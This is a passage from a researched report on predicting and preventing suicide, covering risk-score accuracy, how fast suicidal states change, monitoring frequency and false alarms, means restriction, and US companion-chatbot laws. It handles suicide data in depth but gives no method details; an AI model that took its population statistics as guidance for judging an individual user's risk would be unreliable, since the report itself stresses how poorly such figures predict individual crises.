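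They compared their requirements with three existing models, which had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48%. Barak-Corren and colleagues tested the model with 33% sensitivity on American hospital patients, but Seyedsalehi and colleagues list it among those nobody could use in practice, because its developers relied on records up to the first suicidal event. Of the other two, the one with 26% sensitivity is accurate enough only for the phone calls.

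The results also depend on the assumptions. If phone calls worked half as well, the required sensitivity would double to 34%. If a health system would pay only $50,000 per year of healthy life, the required sensitivity would rise to 57%, which none of the three models reached.

A larger problem is that the estimates of how well the two treatments work come mostly from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after an attempt. Someone who gets an unexpected call because of a score may respond quite differently. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend pilot projects rather than a wide roll-out. Even if their assumptions hold, the gains are modest. Using a model with a sensitivity of 25% would reduce yearly suicides from 15.3 per 100,000 people to 14.8 with phone calls, or to 13.8 with therapy.

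Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic modelling study of OxMIS in which English mental health services saved money, and patients did slightly better, when everyone with a predicted risk above 1% got more intensive care.

### Why two reviews from 2025 disagree

The review by Seyedsalehi and colleagues and the meta-analysis by Spittal and colleagues, published within a month of each other, seem to conflict. Seyedsalehi's team calls blanket criticism of the models' accuracy unsupported by evidence, while Spittal's team considers the algorithms too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

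The two reviews disagree much less about the data. Both include Simon's 2018 study, and both describe most of the research as poor. Spittal and colleagues even say the algorithms have good accuracy as measured by the AUC. Their pooled AUC for suicide in cohort studies was 0.69, and OxMIS, one of the five models the other review recommends, scored 0.70 in Finland.

Spittal and colleagues averaged the results of many algorithms, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues chose not to average and looked for individual models that had performed well in testing. An average is a good guide to what a hospital would get from a typical algorithm, but a hospital can look for a better one. The meta-analysis covered only machine learning, so its 53 studies don't include OxMIS.

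The two groups differ more on what counts as accurate enough. Seyedsalehi and colleagues judge models by discrimination and calibration, which don't depend on a threshold. Spittal and colleagues give more weight to sensitivity and positive predictive value when a model flags about 5% of patients. They describe two hypothetical situations in which the positive predictive value, at almost 80%, would be high enough to be clinically useful.

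Under the decision formula, a threshold of almost 80% is right only if an intervention harms someone who did not need it between three and four times as much as it helps someone who did. That might be true of a long compulsory admission that rarely works, but it can't be true of a phone call, for which Ross and colleagues arrived at a threshold of 0.8%.

Each standard suits a different use. Spittal and colleagues are thinking of services that admit or closely observe "high-risk" patients and send the others home, and the models are plainly not good enough for that. Seyedsalehi and colleagues imagine a clinician who sees the percentage alongside a full assessment of the patient's needs. The models' defenders have the better argument where help is scarce and fairly harmless, provided that patients without a flag keep the care they would have had anyway. But a good C index cannot show that patients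 end up safer, and in 2024 Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured the effect of using any suicide model in practice.

### Who is at risk, but not when

The models are still not good at following day-to-day changes, as Fanshawe and Fazel acknowledge. Simon and colleagues had no information on job loss, bereavement or the end of a relationship.

In the veterans' study, the suicide rate in the first week after discharge was about five times the rate in the second half of the year. Kessler and colleagues therefore built separate models for periods from one week to twelve months. The twelve-month model predicted suicides in the first week better than the one-week model did, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.67.

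The most likely reason is that a year contains many more suicides for the software to learn from. The best forecast for the coming week came from a model built to predict risk over the coming year, and that model mostly identifies people whose risk stays high for a long time. That is good enough for deciding whom to offer months of therapy, but it gives a clinician very little idea of which night a patient will be in danger.

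## The case for tracking risk hour by hour, and whether checks can keep up

Some psychologists think the field has focused too much on who will attempt suicide and too little on when. *Nonlinear change processes and the emergence of suicidal behavior* (Bryan, Butner and colleagues, 2020) makes this criticism of theories of suicide, which mostly try to explain who dies.

Real-time monitoring is meant to detect when someone's risk rises, using readings from a phone or watch or several short surveys a day (called ecological momentary assessment). A clinic or an app could then respond that same evening, without relying on a score from an appointment weeks earlier. For this to work, the checks have to identify people while they are in danger, and the alarms have to be right often enough that staff keep answering them.

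### Baseline risk and the suicidal mode

The main theory behind this approach is fluid vulnerability theory, which the psychologist David Rudd set out in 2006. *Web-Based Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing for Adults With Suicidal Ideation*, the protocol for a trial of a trauma therapy, briefly describes it. In this theory, each person has a baseline level of risk and the potential for at least one "suicidal mode", a temporary state in which thoughts, feelings, bodily reactions and behaviour work together. An external event or an internal one, such as a memory, can trigger this state.

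*Temporal dynamics in suicide* (2025), from the American Board of Professional Psychology, gives the example of Sergeant Rodriguez, who had managed mild depression well for two years. Within one month, his relationship ended, he got into trouble over a minor offence, and he missed a promotion. He had coped with earlier setbacks, but these three together moved him from long-standing suicidal thoughts to active planning.

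Rodriguez's diagnosis and medical history would have changed little over that month, so a model built on health records might have given him nearly the same score at the start and end. Supporters of real-time monitoring want to measure what changed in between.

### How risk can jump

Standard screening assumes that people move towards suicide in steps, from wishing to be dead to thinking about suicide, planning it, and then acting. The Columbia scale, for example, treats a plan as more severe than a thought. Bryan and Rudd (2016) argued that researchers also need models in which risk changes unevenly, and Bryan's later work uses one from mathematics, the cusp catastrophe model.

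The model suits systems with positive feedback, where a change sets off more change in the same direction. For instance, someone under stress might sleep badly and then cope worse with the stress. According to *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* (2021), the stronger the feedback, the more abruptly the system responds to stress.

In the standard equation, *x* is the person's level of risk, *s* is stress and *k* is the strength of the feedback. Risk settles at a value where

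*x*³ − *kx* = *s*

The units are arbitrary, but some numbers show how differently two people can react to the same small rise in stress:

- With weak feedback (*k* = −3), raising *s* from 1.9 to 2.1 moves *x* from 0.57 to 0.62.
- With strong feedback (*k* = 3), raising *s* all the way from −3 to 1.9 moves *x* only from −2.1 to −1.2. Raising *s* from 1.9 to 2.1 then sends *x* up to 2.0, because the low resting point disappears at *s* = 2.

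The person with strong feedback would show fairly little change until the jump. After that, *x* stays high until *s* falls below −2, which is lower than the level that set off the jump. If the model is right, a safeguard that switches off once stress returns to the level that triggered it will switch off too early.

Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, use the model to explain why people reach an attempt by different routes. Some people have suicidal thoughts, then make a plan, then act, while others have the thoughts and act without a plan. In the most extreme case, a person goes straight from no suicidal thoughts to an attempt, because the states in between are unstable and people spend little or no time in them.

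*Nonlinear Change Processes During Psychotherapy Characterize Patients Who Have Made Multiple Suicide Attempts* (Bryan and Rudd, 2018) provides some direct evidence for two stable states, at least in one group. The study followed 76 American soldiers during a short course of therapy. Among soldiers with several past attempts, suicidal thoughts tended to settle at either a low or a high intensity, and intensities in between were unstable. Soldiers with one attempt or none had only the low stable state. Sudden jumps may therefore be typical of people who have attempted suicide repeatedly and unusual in everyone else, though 76 people is a small sample to divide into three groups.

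### How long a suicidal state lasts

The most detailed measurements of how quickly these states change come from Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*. They recruited 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week, about two-thirds of whom had attempted suicide before. For 42 days, an app sent each person five surveys a day, at least 90 minutes apart. On up to four days a week, it also sent bursts of six surveys, ten minutes apart. Participants completed 20,255 surveys, rating their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so from 0 to 10.

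Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average, but the estimates depended heavily on how often the app asked. In this table, "moderate" means a rating of 4 to 7 and "severe" means 8 to 10:

| Average length of state | Surveys hours apart | Surveys ten minutes apart | All surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate desire | 5.6 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Severe desire | 9.5 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
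| Moderate intent | 4.0 hours | 0.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Severe intent | 9.4 hours | 1.2 hours | 3.0 hours |

Widely spaced surveys make episodes look longer than they are. If someone gives a rating of 9 at noon and again at six, the data look like one six-hour episode, even if the person felt much better at three. Surveys ten minutes apart can make episodes look shorter, because a person who wavers between 7 and 8 seems to leave and re-enter the severe state though very little has changed. Each burst of surveys also lasted only an hour, so the lengths of longer episodes are estimates from the statistical model. The true average for severe desire is probably between 1.4 and 9.5 hours, and the combined estimate of about three hours is a reasonable guess.

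A desire rating predicted later desire for about 20 hours, whereas an intent rating was out of date after two or three. High desire tended to come before high intent, and the link was strongest when they were two to three hours apart. Coppersmith and colleagues see this gap as a possible window for intervention. An app that asked only about intent would be tracking the faster-changing of the two, and would usually detect rising risk later.

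Thirty-one participants rated their intent at 8 or higher at least once. Six of them did so only in the ten-minute bursts, so five surveys a day would have missed their high ratings. However, most participants' usual answer to both questions was 0. The study shows how quickly suicidal thoughts come and go, but it did not measure suicidal behaviour, so it cannot show whether attempts follow the same timing.

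Not everyone changes this fast. In *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* (2026), Großmann, Lühr and colleagues surveyed 51 patients aged 12 to 18 in German psychiatric hospitals, seven times a day for a week. They asked about suicidal ideation, which ranges from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts of ending one's life. Differences between patients accounted for 58% of the variation in their answers, and changes within the same patient for the other 42%. On a scale from 4 to 20, the typical change from one survey to the next was about three points. Only 2% of changes were larger than eight points, and some patients hardly varied all week.

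These patients were in hospital, and the researchers left out anyone at acute risk, so adolescents in crisis at home may well vary more. But the pattern is similar in adults. In *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2024) surveyed 82 people in the Netherlands with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, and about two-thirds of the variation was between people. Suicidal thoughts change within hours, but the person's usual level still explains more than half of the differences in these studies, so the slogan "when, not who" is too strong.

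### How often would anyone have to check?

How many episodes a given schedule of checks can find depends on how long the episodes last. Suppose episodes last *D* hours on average and a check takes place every *T* hours, day and night. Suppose also that episode lengths follow an exponential distribution, so an episode is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has lasted.

1. An episode can start at any point between two checks, so the next check comes *u* hours later, where *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*.
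2. The chance that the episode is still going at that check is e^(−*u*/*D*).
3. Averaging this over all values of *u* gives the chance that a check falls within the episode:

(*D*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*D*))

With one check a day and an average episode length of 9.5 hours, a service would find (9.5/24) × (1 − e^(−24/9.5)), or 36%, of severe episodes. With an average length of 1.4 hours, it would find only 6%. A service that relied on the 9.5-hour figure from the widely spaced surveys could therefore overestimate the share it finds by a factor of about six.

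Checking more often finds more episodes but also raises more false alarms. A tool with 95% specificity wrongly flags 5% of the people who are not in an episode at each check. Over 30 daily checks, about 79% of people who had no episodes would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^30).

That calculation treats each check as independent. In practice a tool may keep misreading the same people, so false alarms would reach fewer than 79% of users but some of them would get a great many. The average stays the same either way, at 1.5 false alarms per person over the 30 days. The next table compares the episodes found with the false alarms raised:

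| Time between checks | Found if episodes average 9.5 hours | Found if they average 3 hours | Found if they average 1.4 hours | False alarms per person in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 6% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| One day | 36% | 12% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Four hours | 82% | 55% | 33% | 9 |
| One hour | 95% | 85% | 71% | 36 |
| Ten minutes | 99% | 97% | 94% | 216 |

A service would need to check roughly every two and a quarter hours to find half of the episodes that average 1.4 hours, and every 18 minutes to find 90%. People can't keep answering surveys that often for long, and they can't answer them while asleep. Großmann's patients were in hospital with study phones and still missed 22% of their surveys. The percentages in the table are therefore optimistic for surveys, though a phone sensor might get closer to them.

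Frequent checks also need very high specificity to be bearable. For no more than 5% of people to have a false alarm in a month, each daily check needs a specificity of 99.8%, and each hourly check needs 99.993%. The health-record models in the previous sections have specificities of around 95%. Software can reduce false alarms by waiting for several worrying readings in a row, but a short episode may be over before it raises the alarm.

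Response time after an alarm also matters. Under the exponential assumption, an episode lasts another *D* hours on average after a check finds it. If staff take an hour to respond, 90% of the episodes that average 9.5 hours will still be under way, compared with 49% of those that average 1.4 hours. Even with OpenAI's review target of under an hour, about half of the shorter episodes could therefore be over before a friend or relative is contacted. The contact could still be worthwhile, since another episode may follow.

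Infrequent checks are better at identifying who has severe episodes than at catching each episode. If someone has a dozen episodes in a month, averaging 1.4 hours each, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of that month's daily checks will fall during an episode. If one does, a clinician would know that this person has severe episodes but would still miss about eleven of the twelve.

### Attempts that begin and end on the same day

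Even very frequent surveys can only detect warning signs if there are any, and in some cases there may be few. Bryan's 2023 study drew on 2,744 patients at six American military primary care clinics. Interviewers phoned them six and twelve months after they joined the study to ask about suicidal thoughts, plans and behaviour, and when each had begun. Suicidal behaviour included completed attempts, attempts that someone else interrupted, and attempts that the patient broke off.

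Fifty-two patients reported suicidal behaviour during the year. Twenty described the expected sequence of thoughts, then a plan, then the behaviour. Another 23 had suicidal thoughts beforehand but no plan. The remaining nine (17%) reported neither, in line with the figures that Teismann and colleagues report.

The timing is more of a problem for monitoring. Thirty of the 52 said their suicidal thoughts or plans had begun on the same day as the behaviour or later, so a survey every evening would often have come too late. Bryan and colleagues call this pattern rapid intensification, and they conclude that even screening every primary care patient may have limited ability to find people at risk of this kind of attempt.

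The study has serious limits. Follow-up data are missing for 35% of the patients, who were younger on average than the rest. The others had to recall when their suicidal thoughts occurred, up to a year afterwards. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* (2025) found that adolescents were more likely to later deny suicidal thoughts they had reported at the time if those thoughts were infrequent or mild. Some of Bryan's patients may have had such thoughts for days and forgotten them. Patients who dated their first thought to after the behaviour could also plausibly have mistaken the dates.

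"The same day" can also mean anything from minutes to many hours. An hourly check would have time to find a thought that began at breakfast before an attempt at night, but not one that began ten minutes before the attempt. The interviews recorded dates but not hours, so they cannot show how many of these patients had a usable warning.

Twenty-one of the 30 had also reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour earlier in their lives, and 11 had screened positive for suicide risk on a questionnaire when they joined the study. Some researchers argue that people with this history have "shelved" an old plan and can return to it quickly. But earlier suicidal thoughts were about as common among patients whose risk rose gradually, and seven of the 30 denied ever having had any before. A clinic could have known that perhaps a third of the group were at risk, but not on which day their risk would rise.

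### Predicting tomorrow's thoughts

If checks cannot be constant, software might predict an episode from the data it already has. Software already predicts suicidal thoughts quite well. Kentopp, Francisco and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth*, sent a survey every evening for 28 days to teenagers who had just left a psychiatric hospital. Their models used answers from 77 of the teenagers to predict whether each would wish to be dead the next day. The models had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of about 88%.

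Information collected in hospital, including depression scores and whether the patient had attempted suicide more than once, did not improve predictions based on the daily surveys. This was true even in the first days at home, when the models had only a few surveys. The finding supports the argument that recent information is more useful than a longer history, at least for predicting suicidal thoughts.

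Much of the accuracy, though, came from the tendency of risk to persist from one day to the next. A rule that assumed tomorrow would be like today had an AUC of 0.83. The most useful predictor in the full models was how long the teenager's wishes to be dead had lasted over the past week, which the researchers had to estimate for most of the relevant days. The models were good at detecting a bad week, which is easier than predicting the first bad evening after a good period.

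The outcome was also common, with participants wishing to be dead on about a third of days. At this sensitivity and specificity, roughly 77% of the model's warnings would be right. Acts of self-harm are far rarer, and at the single-day base rate in the earlier example of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, only about one warning in 200 would be right.

A study of phone screenshots shows how easily a program can seem to predict when someone will have suicidal thoughts by learning who tends to have them. In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied 70 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour, capturing their phone screens every five seconds during use for 28 days. The researchers trained image-reading AI models to use the last two hours of screenshots to predict whether a person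 would report suicidal thoughts in the next survey.

When the models were trained on the first 70% of each person's surveys and predicted the rest, the best AUC was 0.83. When they predicted for people who were not in the training data, it was about 0.50, no better than chance. Jacobucci and colleagues then replaced every prediction with the average prediction for that person, which removed all information about timing. The AUC rose slightly, to 0.86. Most of the accuracy in the first test had come from identifying which people often had suicidal thoughts.

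The models still provided some information about timing. For the 39 people whose later surveys included both good and bad moments, they ranked each person's moments with a median AUC of 0.70. That is useful but modest, given that the software had access to nearly everything on their phones. The models also need a few weeks of data about a person first, which is a long time for someone who has just come home from hospital. For new people, counting crisis-related words on the screen gave an AUC of 0.62, which was better than the complex models achieved.

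People can also predict their own suicidal thoughts. In *Do people know how suicidal they will be?* (2024), Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues asked 94 adults each night how strong their suicidal thoughts would be the next day. Their forecasts of suicidal desire were exactly right on 35% of days, too high on 37% and too low on 27%. Their forecasts of intent were exactly right on 57% of days and too low on 15%. Most errors were small and a nightly question takes little effort, so it is worth asking. But people who wrongly expect a day with few suicidal thoughts are also the least likely to have arranged help.

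### Predicting an attempt is harder

Very few monitoring studies predict suicidal acts, because few occur during a study, even in a high-risk group. Auerbach, Bloom and colleagues (2025) came closer than most in *Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*. They tracked the phone locations of 186 adolescents for six months and recorded 33 suicidal events among 20 of them. These included eight actual attempts, as well as attempts the adolescents broke off, emergency visits and hospital admissions.

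When an adolescent spent longer at home than usual, the odds of an event in the following week roughly doubled. The confidence interval was 1.15 to 3.45 times the usual odds, so the true effect could range from slight to large. A model using only time at home had an AUC of 0.64, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.78. Adding other location data or the adolescents' clinical history did not help.

Time at home did not predict suicidal thoughts in the following week, and nothing in the study predicted which adolescents would have an event. These results are odd if thoughts lead to acts in an orderly way, but they may be chance in a small sample. They could also mean that sensors would have to measure different things to detect thoughts and acts.

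Even when the odds doubled, the estimated chance of an event stayed below 1% in any given week, however long the adolescent had been at home. A parent could reasonably respond to such a warning by suggesting going out or asking how things are, but it would be a poor reason to take anyone to hospital.

Phone sensors keep collecting data when people stop answering surveys. Auerbach and colleagues had location data for about 75% of days, but the adolescents in their study completed only 41% of their weekly surveys. Sensors also don't depend on people admitting to suicidal thoughts, which many conceal.

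There is still little research on such sensors. In *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found 14 studies from 2015 to 2025 that linked phone or wearable readings to suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and only six of them attempted prediction. The AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.89, with the highest coming from a single study of heart rate variability (the small differences in time between heartbeats). Measures of sleep and movement rarely showed a clear link. The researchers did not grade the quality of the studies, and they call for tests on new groups of people. The screenshot results make such tests especially important.

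### Whether variability is itself a warning sign

Some researchers suspect that people whose suicidal thoughts vary widely in intensity are in more danger than people whose thoughts are steady, even when those steady thoughts are severe. One explanation is that unpredictable distress is harder to bear. Kivelä and colleagues cite a study of hospital patients in which this variability predicted suicide attempts after discharge better than the intensity of the thoughts or the patients' clinical history did.

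Their own study sorted 82 adults into three groups by the frequency, intensity and variability of their thoughts. One group had intense, nearly constant thoughts with moderate variability. Another had less intense thoughts that varied a lot, and the third had mild thoughts that varied little. Attempts over the next year were more common in the first two groups than in the third.

Both groups with more attempts also had more frequent and more intense thoughts, so this finding can't separate the role of variability from that of frequency or intensity. Ratings that stay near zero can't vary much. Only 36 people had enough follow-up data to be included, and seven of them attempted suicide. The researchers kept everyone who reported an attempt but dropped anyone else who left before the end of the year, which made attempts look more common than they were among the people who started.

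If the link holds up in larger studies, monitoring could have a more practical use. Two or three weeks of surveys could show which patients change too quickly for weekly appointments, so that they could get more frequent contact or a more detailed plan for sudden crises. How much a person varies may be fairly stable, in which case a clinic could measure it once and use the result for months.

### Which thresholds survive

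When someone's risk is volatile, a fixed label clearly can't show how they are today, as NHS England argues. Even if the longest estimates of episode length are right, a weekly check would find only 6% of severe episodes.

A threshold based on a person's usual level of risk is much less affected by hour-to-hour changes. More than half of the variation in suicidal thoughts is between people, and those differences don't disappear overnight, so a clinic can still use a score to decide whom to offer months of therapy.

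Thresholds on a person's present state can also work if the check happens at the right time. A chatbot can check whenever the person writes, so checks are very close together during a conversation but may be days apart otherwise. Their success therefore depends on people writing to the chatbot during an episode and saying something that reveals it.

Acting earlier also gains time, but it causes more false alarms. In Coppersmith's ten-minute surveys, someone with moderate desire had a 29% chance of being in the severe state an hour later. An app that responded to moderate desire could reach some people before the worst point, but about seven in ten of its alerts would go to people who were not in the severe state an hour later. That is acceptable if the alert is a reminder to look at a safety plan, but much harder to justify if it is a call to the person's family. It is uncertain whether even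 the reminder helps, since the evidence for intervening at such moments lags behind enthusiasm for doing so, according to *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (2026).

A threshold on suicidal thoughts cannot help people who have no such thoughts before they act. If the nine patients in Bryan's study remembered correctly, more frequent surveys would not have identified them. Only a safeguard already in place could have protected them.

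## The case for protecting every user without identifying anyone

Car makers fit seat belts in every car because nobody can tell which drivers will crash. Much of public health also puts protection in place before anyone needs it. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the best-known argument for this approach in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). A large group of people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small group at high risk, so a programme for the high-risk group alone may miss most cases.

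The drawback of protecting everyone is that each person benefits very little, since most would have been fine without the protection. Rose called this the prevention paradox.

### The paradox in numbers

Imagine a chatbot with 10 million users, divided into two groups. The figures are invented:

| Group | Users | Chance of a suicide attempt within a year | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
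| Everyone else | 9,900,000 | 0.15% | 14,850 |

High-risk users are 33 times as likely as other users to attempt suicide, but other users make about three-quarters of the attempts. If the company could identify high-risk users perfectly and prevent 30% of their attempts, it would prevent 1,500 attempts. A safeguard for all 10 million users would prevent 1,985 even if it stopped only 10% of attempts.

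It would also affect about 5,000 users for each attempt it prevented. On the scale used earlier, where preventing an attempt is worth 1,000 points, the average gain is about 0.2 points per user. An unwanted helpline message counted as a loss of 0.01 points, so a mildly annoying safeguard would still be worthwhile. A rule that took a useful service away from millions of people could easily do more harm than good.

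Risk is more concentrated among psychiatric patients than in this example, so targeting works fairly well for that group. Universal protection could help most with the many people who attempt or die by suicide without any recent mental health treatment or diagnosis, since no clinic would have given them a risk score.

### Limiting access to lethal means

The best evidence that universal protection prevents suicides comes from measures that make lethal means harder to get. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain switched to a less toxic domestic gas supply. *The British gas suicide story and its criminological implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that yearly suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Suicide was becoming more common in most of Europe at the time.

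Later measures were narrower. Britain limited the pack size of a common painkiller in 1998, and Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2013 that deaths from it were 43% below the earlier trend over the following 11 years, or about 765 fewer. In *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots*, Pirkis and colleagues (2013) pooled studies of barriers at places where many people had died and found that deaths there fell by 86%.

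Some people do switch to another place or method. In the barrier studies, deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%, but from a much lower starting point, so deaths of this kind still fell by 28% across the cities studied. After the gas supply changed, suicides by other methods partly offset the fall among younger people, according to a 2000 re-analysis by David Gunnell and colleagues. The painkiller figure covers deaths from one drug, so it doesn't measure the overall fall in suicide. These are all before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the effect, though they are very unlikely to explain all of an 86% fall at one site.

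Volatility is much less of a problem for these measures than for a risk score. A severe episode lasts a few hours on average, and a person who cannot reach lethal means during that time may survive even if no clinician knew about the crisis. The measures may also protect people who recall no suicidal thoughts before an attempt.

### What chatbot companies can do for everyone

The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to refuse to give anyone detailed information that would help them harm themselves. OpenAI says it has trained its models to do this since early 2023. But people can find such information elsewhere much more easily than they could replace a household gas supply, so refusing probably has a smaller effect.

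In a 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that when the media reported how a celebrity had died by suicide, deaths by the same method rose by about 30%. That figure can't be applied to a private conversation, because news coverage reaches millions of people, who may grieve for the celebrity or identify with them. But the finding does suggest that withholding details can prevent some deaths even when the information is available elsewhere.

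Companies have also changed how their products work, mostly for minors. They announced these measures themselves:

| Company | Measure | Who it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reminders to take a break during long sessions | All ChatGPT users | August 2025 |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat, after a transition period with a daily time limit | Under-18s | November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Software that estimates age and applies stricter content settings | Accounts that appear to belong to under-18s | January 2026 |
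| Meta | Pause on access to AI characters | Teenagers | Announced January 2026 |

Universal design can also protect people who are in danger from someone else. An abusive partner who shares a device may find a saved conversation about how to leave. In *AI's Next Safety Test*, D'Rosario (2025) proposes a quick-exit button on every chatbot, which would open a neutral page and clear all traces of the session. Many domestic violence websites already have one. Other users could ignore the button, and nobody would have to tell the company that they were being abused.

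### Which legal duties wait for a warning sign

Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths helped push American states to regulate companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York and California have since passed second, stricter laws that also take effect in 2027.

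This table separates the duties in the New York and California laws by what triggers them:

| Law | Start | Every user | Minors | After a user expresses suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Notice that the chatbot is not human, at the start and every three hours | Nothing extra | Referral to crisis services |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is artificial, if users could be misled; a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | If the company knows the user's age: AI notice, break reminder every three hours, limits on sexual content | Referral to crisis services |
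| New York's ban on unsafe features | 1 January 2027 | Twelve kinds of feature off until an age check shows the user is an adult | The same features stay off | Nothing extra; the companion law still applies |
| California's SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Child protections for all users, if the company does not determine ages | Sessions of one hour, two hours a day, memory and notifications off | For children: crisis referral, and for an imminent threat a parent alert or a direct link to a crisis line |

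The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains both kinds of protection in a single clause. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to anyone unless it has a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, but the referral to a crisis line depends on the user expressing suicidal thoughts. New York's companion chatbot law, the State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), depends even more on detection. It requires reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while its main duty towards every user is to tell them that they are not talking to a human.

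All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require companies to detect suicidal expressions and refer the user to help. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, object that the first New York and California laws leave out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. Oregon's law goes a little further by requiring the chatbot to do more for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to escalate repeated or severe cases.

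The three-hour reminders do apply without a warning sign, and in New York they apply to every user. The law firm ZwillGen lists five other states whose laws require repeated AI notices for all users: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Rhode Island and Washington. The reminders may help people who spend all evening with a chatbot, but they are poorly timed for an acute suicidal crisis, which can end before the first one appears. If the conversation and the episode start together, the exponential assumption from the previous section implies that 37% of episodes averaging three hours would still be under way at the first reminder, and only 12% of those averaging 1.4 hours.

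California's newer law comes closest to making universal protection the default. Most state laws protect minors only once the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that SB 1119 instead requires companies to either determine every user's age or give everyone the child protections. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing for wrongful death, supported the bill.

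California may have weaker rules on chatbots for minors in the first half of 2027 than it has today. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the break reminders, and sets no later date for the deletion. The replacements start on 1 July 2027. The crisis protocol for all users stays in force.

### What universal rules cost the people they protect

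Many people who turn to chatbots for mental health support say that they benefit. In a poll of 2,000 UK adults in late 2025, Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* found that 37% had used one for this purpose. Among those users:

| Reported experience | Share |
|---|---|
| Found chatbots very or somewhat beneficial | 66% |
| Felt less alone | 27% |
| Got useful information on managing suicidal thoughts | 21% |
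| Avoided a potential mental health crisis | 20% |
| Received harmful information about suicide | 11% |
| Had symptoms of psychosis triggered or made worse | 11% |
| Had self-harm or suicidal thoughts triggered | 9% |

These are people's own judgements, with no comparison group. Someone whose suicidal thoughts grew worse during a conversation can't know whether the thoughts would have worsened anyway, and the same doubt applies to the 20% who think they avoided a crisis. One person may also appear in several rows, so subtracting the harms from the benefits would be meaningless. But the poll shows that a universal restriction would affect many people who value the service. A quarter of the users had turned to chatbots because of long waits for mental health support, and they may have little other help while they wait.

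Some safeguards remove far more of the benefits than others. Feeling less alone doesn't depend on receiving harmful information about suicide, so a company could withhold that information and keep nearly all of the benefits in the table. A time limit or a ban removes helpful and harmful conversations alike. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in October 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure the software would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. He was concerned that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors (Newsday, 2025).

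Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans did not work on social media and should not be carried over to chatbots. Her paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favors parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Parental controls, which SB 1119 includes, let parents loosen a rule that doesn't suit their child, but they do little for a child whose parents are absent or part of the problem.

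Uniform caution can also push people away. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation during a crisis effectively abandons the user, which may itself be harmful. They add that some people avoid helplines because they fear being committed to a psychiatric hospital. If a chatbot answers every mention of despair with only a phone number, these people may stop mentioning it. A company can avoid this by having its chatbot refuse the dangerous request but keep talking to the person.

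The one-hour session limit is harder to defend on this point. If conversations began at the start of severe episodes, about half the episodes would still be under way after an hour if they average 1.4 hours, and about three-quarters if they average three. The clause on session limits has no exception for a child in crisis. The cut-off might help if the chatbot had been making things worse, but it could do real harm if the chatbot had been keeping the child company until someone came home. Letting a crisis conversation run past the hour would reduce that danger, but the company would then have to detect the crisis.

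### Age checks are also a form of identification

Restrictions for minors avoid forecasting who will self-harm, but they still require identifying who is a minor. Age is much easier to establish than suicide risk, since a document can confirm it. But software that classifies users by age can still make many errors. Suppose that 10% of a million users are minors and that the software classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly. It would restrict 90,000 minors, miss 10,000, and wrongly restrict 90,000 adults, so half of the restricted accounts would belong to adults.

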